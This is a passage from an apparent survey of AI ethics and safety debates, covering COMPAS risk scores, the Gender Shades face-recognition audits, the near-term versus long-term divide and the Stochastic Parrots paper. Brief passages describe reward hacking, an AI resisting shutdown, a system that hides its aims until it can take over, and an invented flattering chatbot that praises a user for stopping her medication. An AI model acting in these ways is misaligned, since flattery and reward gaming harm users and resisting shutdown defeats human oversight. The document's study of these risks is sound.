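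The argument is sound, but as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on whom police arrest. Nobody can therefore say how much of the difference between 43 and 30 per cent would disappear if policing were even-handed, or show that the whole difference is real.

### What the case did to the field

COMPAS gave researchers a public data set and a precisely defined dispute, and they wrote many papers about it. Chouldechova defined four criteria: calibration, predictive parity, equal error rates and statistical parity, which requires the software to score the same proportion of each group as high. She set statistical parity aside as hard to justify for predicting crime, although it suits hiring or admissions. Others proposed dozens more definitions and tested them on the Broward file. By 2019 Barenstein thought the file was perhaps the most widely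 used data set in the field, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, calls COMPAS the most extensively studied case. The file included 998 people who should not have been in it, which suggests that its users rarely checked the data.

Computer scientists are trained to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything outside it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper at the 2019 FAT* conference, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues applied the sociotechnical view to fairness. They called the mistake of checking only the box the "framing trap". A score with perfectly balanced errors can still produce unequal detention if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others.

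Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness and has since moved to other work, takes the objection further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026). Even if ProPublica had found no racial difference, he argues, officials would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed, based on a forecast that defendants could barely understand or challenge. He thinks that concentrating on discrimination pushed such questions aside, partly because it gave computer scientists a tractable problem, lawyers an existing body of law and companies something they could fix without changing much. He credits the fairness movement with forcing some firms and public bodies to repair discriminatory systems. He still regards unequal error rates as a useful sign that the wider system may be discriminatory, but he does not think engineers should build in equal error rates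 as a constraint.

How agencies use COMPAS today supports his concern. A dataset from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists it as Michigan's standard tool for parole. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a jail in New Mexico, says hundreds of jurisdictions use it. The jail uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people. Severson examined 40,170 bookings between 2021 and 2024 and found that the software was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing people who broke jail rules from people who didn't, scoring 0.585 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that small advantage arose because people in higher security stayed longer and had more time to break a rule. After allowing for length of stay, Severson found that people in minimum and medium security broke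 rules at almost the same rate. Ten years after ProPublica's article, the report compares results by age and sex but not by race.

Outsiders still cannot reproduce the scores because, according to Severson, Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights. NAPSA, the association of American pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools validated by a local study.

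Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought COMPAS to readers interested in AI safety. It covers the dispute alongside chapters on machines that learn from rewards and machines that try to infer what people want, and treats them all as systems that fail to do what their makers or society intended. The comparison works well for the arrest data. The county wanted to know who would commit crimes, but the software learned to predict who would be arrested, much as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* learns to avoid seeing messes instead of cleaning them up. The comparison works less well for the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Even a score built on perfect crime records would distribute its mistakes unequally if the groups' true crime rates differed. Someone would have to decide which inequality to accept, and the sheriff who buys the software and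 the defendant it scores may well disagree.

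## Gender Shades and the audit of face analysis

In the COMPAS dispute, only near-perfect prediction could have satisfied every standard of fairness at once. Fairness is easier to achieve in software that labels faces as male or female, because its makers can bring errors close to zero for everyone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed how far three commercial products were from doing so. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research and whose departure from Google in 2020 set off a much larger dispute.

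### How an average hides a failure

Researchers score face software on benchmarks, which are standard collections of labelled photographs. One of the best known, Labeled Faces in the Wild, consists of celebrity pictures and is, by one estimate, 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white. The developers of a leading system reported 97.35 per cent accuracy on it without giving separate figures by race or gender. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two newer benchmarks, Adience and IJB-A, by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2 per cent of Adience and 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, which a US government agency had released as geographically diverse. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

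A program can have high overall accuracy and still fail often for one group. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 faces, 50 of them of darker-skinned women. A program mislabels 17 of those 50 and 13 of the other 950. Its maker can advertise 97 per cent accuracy, although the program mislabels about a third of the darker-skinned women. The maker could even reach 98 per cent by correcting ten of the other 13 mistakes and none of the 17.

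The remedy is subgroup evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group and for the overlaps between groups. That requires a test set with enough people in every overlap, so Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had high shares of women, and government websites offered the portraits under permissive licences.

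Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because people of one race vary widely in skin colour and countries define races differently. Three annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist then decided the final labels. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only "male" and "female" because the products did. They acknowledged that this ignores transgender people.

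In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. These are the percentages of faces that each product got wrong:

| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
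| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, the measure at issue in the COMPAS case. But their figures are consistent with each other only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that the software mislabelled, which is how most readers have interpreted it.

Microsoft's classifier misclassified 12.9 per cent of darker faces and 10.7 per cent of women, but 20.8 per cent of darker women, so neither skin type nor gender alone shows the size of the problem. The overall error rate also depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. With the same error rates for each group but IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3.

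The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the 437 South Africans alone, a group with consistent portraits and both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's classifier made mistakes there only on darker women, mislabelling 23.8 per cent of them. The check is persuasive, though the group included only about 27 lighter women. It does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data might also be responsible.

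### The repeat test and Amazon's objections

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results with the company names removed. They named the companies publicly the following February. IBM soon announced new software. According to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman*, IBM said its error rate for darker women had dropped to about 3.5 per cent.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 at Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 at IBM. IBM had reported a much lower rate because it counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Accuracy for other groups did not suffer, and each product's overall error fell by 5.7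 to 8.3 percentage points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software, Rekognition, mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5 per cent. Neither made any mistakes on lighter men. The contrast suggests that naming the first three companies made a difference, but it does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait, although the researchers had not given them the benchmark.

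Amazon was already selling Rekognition to police, and Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business, publicly rejected the findings. He argued that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, so the results did not apply to police searches. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99 per cent confidence. He said Amazon's own test at that threshold, using parliamentary portraits and a million other faces, had produced no false matches.

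Buolamwini replied that a company whose software fails on one face task probably has flaws in its other face products, and that all of them need testing. She also objected that a high score on a large benchmark means little if nobody knows whose faces it contains. Wood was right that the two tasks differ, and Raji and Buolamwini later warned against inferring one kind of error from the other. But Amazon only recommended the 99 per cent threshold, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told reporters that it did not use a threshold at all. In April 2019 more than two dozen researchers defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. One was Yoshua Bengio, who later became a leading voice on catastrophic risk from AI.

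### From gender labels to police searches

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, examined face matching in December 2019. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting the study. NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from mug shots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. Amazon had not submitted its software. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, most algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, sometimes 10 or 100 times as many, as MIT Technology Review reported. In one-to-many searches, in which police look for a suspect among thousands or millions of photographs, African American women were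 the most likely to be falsely matched, according to Harwell (2019) in the *Washington Post*.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shop theft he had not committed, after face recognition software falsely matched his driving-licence photograph to the shop's video.

Opponents of police face recognition used the audits in their campaigns. Buolamwini described both audits in written testimony to Congress (Buolamwini 2019), and shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked Amazon to stop selling to police. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and Somerville and Oakland followed that summer. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely.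 Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. The timing suggests that the protests, more than the error rates, persuaded the companies to act.

Police continued to use facial recognition after these withdrawals because specialist firms still supplied it. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that British forces mainly use software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. UK forces run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

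The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind those searches. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images for people who were not in it, so any match was false. The software gives each match a similarity score and discards those below a threshold the operator sets. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The figure for Black women is imprecise because it comes from only about 60 women, each photographed several times, but the gap is very large. A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns.

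At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed about 8 per cent of the people in the database. Police leaders had tried a stricter threshold and then abandoned it after forces complained. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the stricter threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The unequal errors therefore resulted partly from a choice by police, who accepted them in exchange for more leads.

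The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that showed no significant differences between groups at some settings in testing. Staff must check every match and look for other evidence. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence. The inspectors said the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

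### The case against an accurate system

Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, now makes few mistakes in London. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* concedes that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as such figures improve. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition by March 2026, and the government is buying 40 more camera vans.

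Many in AI ethics had always also objected to face recognition on grounds other than accuracy. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. Even a system that never makes a mistake lets the authorities identify anyone at a protest, a clinic or a place of worship. Raji and Buolamwini also warned that smaller error gaps would not remove the threat to privacy and civil liberties.

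Accuracy also cannot correct bias in whom officers choose to scan. In 2025 people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those whom South Wales officers selected for a face check by smartphone, but about 7 per cent of the area's population and 11 per cent of people arrested, according to *Guardian* figures in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). There were only 271 checks, so the exact ratio is uncertain. American immigration agents also scan faces by phone, with an app called Mobile Fortify. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota as part of a surveillance dragnet, and a more accurate app would make that dragnet more effective.

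Reducing the error gap can itself cause harm. To make its software work on more kinds of face, IBM assembled a data set of Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to their use in face recognition. Microsoft had almost eliminated its gender classifier's errors on the benchmark, but in 2022 it announced that it would retire the classifier, along with tools meant to read emotions.

Supporters of police use point to the arrests and to public opinion. In Home Office research from 2025, 64 per cent of people supported it and 11 per cent opposed it. Supporters favour regulation as the remedy, and the Home Office promises a specific law and an independent oversight body in its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Whether that would answer the objection depends on whether the law bans some uses or only sets conditions for them.

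The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) has campaigned both against particular uses of face scans and for regulation of the technology. Buolamwini opposed the US tax agency's plan to make taxpayers verify their identity with a face scan, and the agency dropped the plan in 2022 after wide protest. She also co-wrote a proposal for a federal office that would sort face technologies by risk, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

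### Why others could copy the method

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products as any paying customer could, without access to the companies' code or training data. They used public photographs and explained how they had chosen and labelled them. Raji carried out the repeat test during a summer internship, when she was a fourth-year engineering student (Do, 2019). Reporting results by subgroup soon became part of the standard documentation for AI models.

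Because the auditors were independent, no company could choose the test or suppress the result. Naming several competitors together meant that any firm that did nothing would look worse than its rivals. The auditors notified the companies before publication, much as a computer security researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. The British government handled its own test differently. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office published the results only in December 2025. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, had heard about them a week before publication and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

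The repeat test checked the companies' promises. Without it, the public would have had only IBM's figure of 3.5 per cent. Later audits often lack these safeguards. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, found that auditing had become popular but remained poorly defined, so a company can say its product has passed an audit without saying who tested it or against what standard.

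## The near-term versus long-term distinction and attempts to replace it

Buolamwini and Raji audited products already on sale, while most safety researchers of the same period worried about systems that nobody had yet built. This difference was easiest to describe by date, so researchers and journalists sorted the dangers of AI, and then the people who studied them, into "near-term" and "long-term".

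### From a list of problems to a name for people

Over 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. The letter came with a list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* under two headings, "short-term" and "long-term". The short-term topics include jobs and wages, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and reliable software. Race, class and gender come up once in that section, as lines along which automation might widen income gaps. The long-term topics concern systems that could outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

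Four technical problems appear in both the short term and the long term: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security and control. In a short-term failure of validity, a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again. In the long-term version, a far more capable system manipulates its own reward signal. Short-term control means handing a car back to its driver safely, while long-term control means being able to switch off a system that has a reason to prevent this, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

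Russell and his co-authors were therefore describing problems that grow more dangerous as systems become more capable. They did not say when the long-term problems would arise. They argued that even a modest chance of building such systems justified some research, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance. "Long-term" already meant "involving much more capable systems", but readers could easily take it to mean "far away".

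Within two years the terms described people too. AI Now put "Near-Term" in the subtitle of its 2016 symposium. That October, Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI experts had split into two groups. One wanted action now against superintelligent computers that might be decades or centuries away, and the other thought this was premature. He later called the groups "futurists" and "presentists".

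Classifying people as near-term or long-term led them to misread one another. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives an example from 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, cited a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that such AI was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for the danger did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether it was important, or even possible, to do useful work on the problem so early.

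Vox, an American news site, brought the split to a general readership in August 2022. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, called the two camps AI ethics and AI alignment, but explained their dispute in terms of time. She wrote that people in ethics thought the alignment camp was ignoring present problems and obsessing over future ones that might never arise. A year later, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) still contrasted people who feared "far-future risks" with people alarmed by what chatbots were doing "right now".

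Piper herself thought the problems were closely related. "AI alignment is just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large," she wrote, because in both cases people hand decisions to systems they don't fully understand and can't always audit. She noted that climate scientists who study today's heatwaves don't condemn colleagues who model the worst case. But climate scientists agree that the same gases cause both, while AI researchers disagree about whether today's failures and a future loss of control have a common cause. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had already listed this disagreement among the likely sources of the divide. Some people see the failures of current systems as small-scale demonstrations of the alignment problem, and others think that extrapolation is unwarranted.

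### A flattering chatbot on four scales

Prunkl and Whittlestone compared published definitions and found that writers used the two labels for several different things, sometimes within one definition. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four choices that a researcher makes:

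- capabilities: whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to study harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

Each is a matter of degree. An invented example shows why it helps to distinguish them. A company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. One night, a woman who has just lost her job tells the chatbot that her sister envies her, that her doctor's pills are making her weak, and that she has decided to stop taking them. The chatbot praises her insight, agrees about her sister and admires her decision. She feels better, gives the conversation five stars and comes back the next night.

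The problem is at the near end of the capabilities scale, since a company could build this chatbot with existing technology. Its impacts range from near-term to long-term. The woman may fall ill within a week, and the quarrel with her sister may last for years. If millions of people get used to a companion that never contradicts them, their expectations of friends and doctors may change over a generation. Certainty also varies. Testers can run scripted conversations and count how often the chatbot endorses a false belief. To learn whether it makes people lonelier, they would have to follow users and a comparison group for months, and they cannot yet observe effects over a generation. Most single conversations do little damage, but the extremity of the total harm depends on the number of users. If 100 million people use the chatbot and one in 10,000 gives up a treatment they need, 10,000 people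 go without it.

Someone who looks at the software would call the chatbot a near-term problem, and someone who looks at the change in friendship would call it a long-term one. Calling it medium-term would be worse, because the software already exists and its effects may last for decades. The label also influences who works on the problem. If a funder classes it as near-term, the grant will probably go to people who audit products and can find out which users come to harm. They may not ask whether a more capable successor, trained on the same ratings, would learn subtler ways of winning approval. That would be a form of the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with a person's approval in place of the robot's points. If the funder classes it as long-term, the grant may go to someone who studies only that successor and not the present harm to users such as the woman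 who goes without her pills.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected problems in which current or slightly better systems have lasting effects, and they placed their own work in that category. They asked colleagues to state which scale they meant and which beliefs lay behind their priorities.

The scales are better for describing problems than for resolving disputes. Researchers must judge how speculative and how severe a takeover by superhuman AI is before they can place it on the scales, and they disagree about both. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that deeper differences remain. Some are moral, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future people, or whether the worst off come first. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will progress and whether work done now can make a difference. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, was questioning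 the value of such early work when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers who look for the largest harms usually have to accept more speculative ones, so plotting researchers on the scales might still show two clusters.

### Redrawing the line, or working across it

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed dividing the field by motive instead of time horizon. He separated "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting, from "societalists", who develop it for the benefit of society. Presentists and futurists would then be allies against colleagues who don't consider the social consequences their responsibility. But the founders of OpenAI said they were building AI to benefit humanity, so they would count as societalists, although many people in AI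 ethics see companies like theirs as the main problem.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh kept the distinction but called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that researchers who work on either have good reasons to take the other seriously. That may persuade a scholar to read more widely, but a foundation with one grant left to award still has to choose which set of issues to fund.

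Stix and Maas proposed a way for people to cooperate without changing their priorities. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think such agreements suit urgent questions that further argument won't settle soon. For example, one person may want researchers to consider misuse before releasing a language model because swindlers and propagandists will use it. Another may want the same rule because a habit of releasing everything could one day put a far more dangerous system in anyone's hands. Stix and Maas saw similar opportunities for agreement on military AI, disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what citizens see and believe.

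Stix and Maas argued from history that a united community has more influence on policy. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the young field of nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed in opposing missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This evidence is only suggestive, because Stix and Maas discuss just three cases, and the scientists who opposed missile defences also had good contacts with officials and Soviet colleagues.

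Stix and Maas acknowledged that their proposal could fail in several ways. People who never discuss their reasons don't know where their agreement ends, so it may collapse when the technology changes. An early deal may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Finally, the parties may agree only on words. A statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" commits them to nothing, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Joint declarations by members of the two communities face this last problem too.

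Two other proposals challenge the assumption that present and future harms have different causes. In one, Raji and Dobbe re-read *Concrete Problems* and show that three of its problems already occur in systems in use. This method works only for failures that have happened. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared a system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to, and such a system would not appear in a record of incidents until it was too late.

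In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is the familiar one, in which an uncontrollable superintelligence suddenly takes over. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken economic and political institutions, until a shock they would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Millions of conversations with a flattering chatbot could contribute to such a collapse, so researchers in both fields have a reason to study the chatbot. The idea is hard to test because nobody knows how much damage institutions can absorb, and almost any harm might count as a contribution. Safety researchers may doubt that the collapse would be permanent, and ethics researchers may object that discrimination is wrong whether or not it contributes to a collapse.

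### The case against bridging

Some people in each community think the two want incompatible things. According to Häggström, Émile Torres, a philosopher and sharp critic of AI safety, regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project. Torres expects safety researchers who now call for a slowdown to join the race once they believe they have solved alignment. If Torres is right, ethics researchers who ally with them to slow AI companies down will lose those allies just when the companies are ready to go ahead.

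The conflict looks equally serious from the safety side. A reply to Piper on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, claims that a general AI that merely reproduced America's systemic racism would be among the best 0.01 per cent of outcomes. Someone who expects extinction by default would read this as a plain comparison of the scale of harms, but to someone who has spent a career fighting that racism, it means that the other side could succeed and leave everything they oppose in place. The writer still recommends "moral trade", in which each side gives the other something it wants without pretending to share its values. Such a trade needs someone who can make promises for each side, and neither community has leaders with that authority.

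In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) say they think the main difference is probably factual. Safety researchers expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. If so, evidence could narrow the gap. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject any attempt to bridge the divide, but believe that most would accept one on reasonable terms. For example, some in AI ethics want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

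Another objection is that the two kinds of work take different skills. The forum reply calls the problems of AI ethics "bounded", because they concern known kinds of unfairness, and those of alignment "unbounded", because a powerful system might do almost anything. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which takes a more critical position, complains that public debate confuses large models that approximate intelligence with statistical decision-making systems. COMPAS is one of the statistical systems, and nobody expects it to resist being switched off. To evaluate it, a researcher needs arrest records, some law and a knowledge of what judges do with a score. This expertise is little help in tracing the computations inside a large neural network to find out whether it is concealing its aims, and the reverse is also true.

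That is a good argument for a division of labour, though it applies less and less to language models, where Häggström finds the continuities between the fields especially clear. Engineers can change what the flattering chatbot's training rewards, but they need psychologists and users to tell them which replies do harm.

### When "long-term" came to mean a few years

In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander urged people who wanted less racist AI now to join forces with people who did not want to be killed by "murderbots in twenty years". Häggström quoted him with approval in June 2024 but already thought twenty years was too relaxed a timeline. In 2020 and 2021, he explains, forecasters usually expected AI capable of deciding humanity's future to be decades away. The most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median of about thirty years. After the rapid progress of generative AI,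 many estimates fell below ten years. Häggström therefore proposed abandoning "near-term" and "long-term", because it is confusing to call an event long-term if many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

Forecasts of this kind have since become more urgent. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report on Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who warned that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. By 2026 some safety researchers expected a catastrophe within a few years. The harms that people called near-term have already lasted longer than that. American jails still use COMPAS ten years after ProPublica published its analysis of the software in 2016.

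Anyone who now calls superhuman AI a long-term concern takes a side on when it will arrive, which is one of the main questions in dispute. The forecasts that it will arrive soon may be wrong, and a sceptic who expects it in fifty years can consistently use the label.

Shorter forecasts also change the moral argument. Someone who expects a disaster within ten years, rather than in a century, can make it a priority out of concern for people now alive, even if they don't care about future generations. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case, but he advises colleagues to stop leading with it in public, partly because it may make ethics researchers think the matter isn't urgent.

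Researchers now mostly sort the field by subject. Roytburg and Miller used "ethics" and "safety" in 2025, as did Silva and Oduro in 2026, while Bo and colleagues asked about kinds of work instead. Thorburn and colleagues point out that many of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, so "ethics" is a poor name for the other camp. Like Silva and Oduro, they also object to using "safety" only for catastrophic risks. They criticized the older terms too, because "near-term" belittles people by suggesting that they are short-sighted and "long-term" can sound like self-praise. Some journalists have stopped describing two camps. McQue's 2026 guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presents a range of competing voices and ideologies.

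The two communities would still disagree about timing even with better names, and this disagreement now affects what they can do together. Stix and Maas hoped for policies that would stay useful however far AI advanced. An ethics researcher may be content with an audit law that takes five years to pass and come into force, because the discrimination it addresses will probably still exist. A safety researcher who expects a catastrophe in three years may agree with every clause of the law but see little reason to spend those years campaigning for it.

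## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the firings at Google

In September 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked the linguist Emily Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper with colleagues from Google and the University of Washington. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and they later became the main concern of AI safety too. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used existing findings, not new experiments, to question whether developers should keep making the models bigger. Before the paper came out, Google told the co-authors it employed to withdraw it or take their names off, and Gebru and then Mitchell lost their jobs.

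### The case against ever larger models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* begins with the energy and money that large language models require. It cites an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 57 average people are responsible for in a year. In machine translation, a gain of 0.1 points on the standard quality score could cost $150,000 in computing. The paper also cites a 2018 analysis by Daniel Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which found that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Bender and colleagues wrote that people in the Maldives may lose their islands to the sea, while nobody builds comparable models in Dhivehi, the language there. They also argued that the expense keeps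 poorer institutions out of the research.

Their second argument was that nobody knew what was in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 570 gigabytes of text that it did not release. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for data sets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. When a model trained on such data harms someone, nobody can trace the fault to its source. Gebru had worked as an engineer at Apple, where every electronic component came with a data sheet, and she had already proposed the same for data sets. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can document.

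The third argument was that a very large data set still represents some people much better than others. To build the data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, OpenAI followed links posted on Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3 it kept the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's data. Another collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words concern sex, so the filter removes pornography but also pages where gay people write about themselves. Each step favours people who already dominate public discussion, and the model learns their prejudices and may preserve them. The Black Lives Matter movement, for example, changed how Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings, but a model keeps the older language until someone pays to retrain it.

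Bender and colleagues also thought that language models were drawing researchers away from better work. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language-processing conferences cited BERT, a Google language model released in 2018. Much of this research measured how well such models did on tests of language understanding, but other researchers had shown that the models relied partly on accidental cues in the questions. Bender and colleagues asked whether the field had learned anything about machine understanding from models that could pass the tests this way, or had been "led down the garden path". They wanted more work on small, carefully chosen data sets and on languages that the large models covered poorly.

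### What "stochastic parrot" means

The fifth argument, about text that people mistake for meaningful speech, gave the paper its title. It depends on a narrow definition of a language model as a system that learns by predicting strings of text. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings, and that a model trained only on text receives only the forms. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and studies their messages until it can answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

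The 2021 paper also considers how readers respond to a language model's output. When people talk, they work out what the other person knows, believes and intends, and they do the same when they read a stranger's words. They do this automatically, so they also see intentions behind a model's output, where Bender and colleagues say there are none. The paper describes a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The word "stochastic" in its title means involving chance.

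The definition of a stochastic parrot concerns whether there is meaning behind a model's words, and it only indirectly implies limits on what the model can do. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only at tasks they can approach by "manipulating linguistic form", but did not say which tasks.

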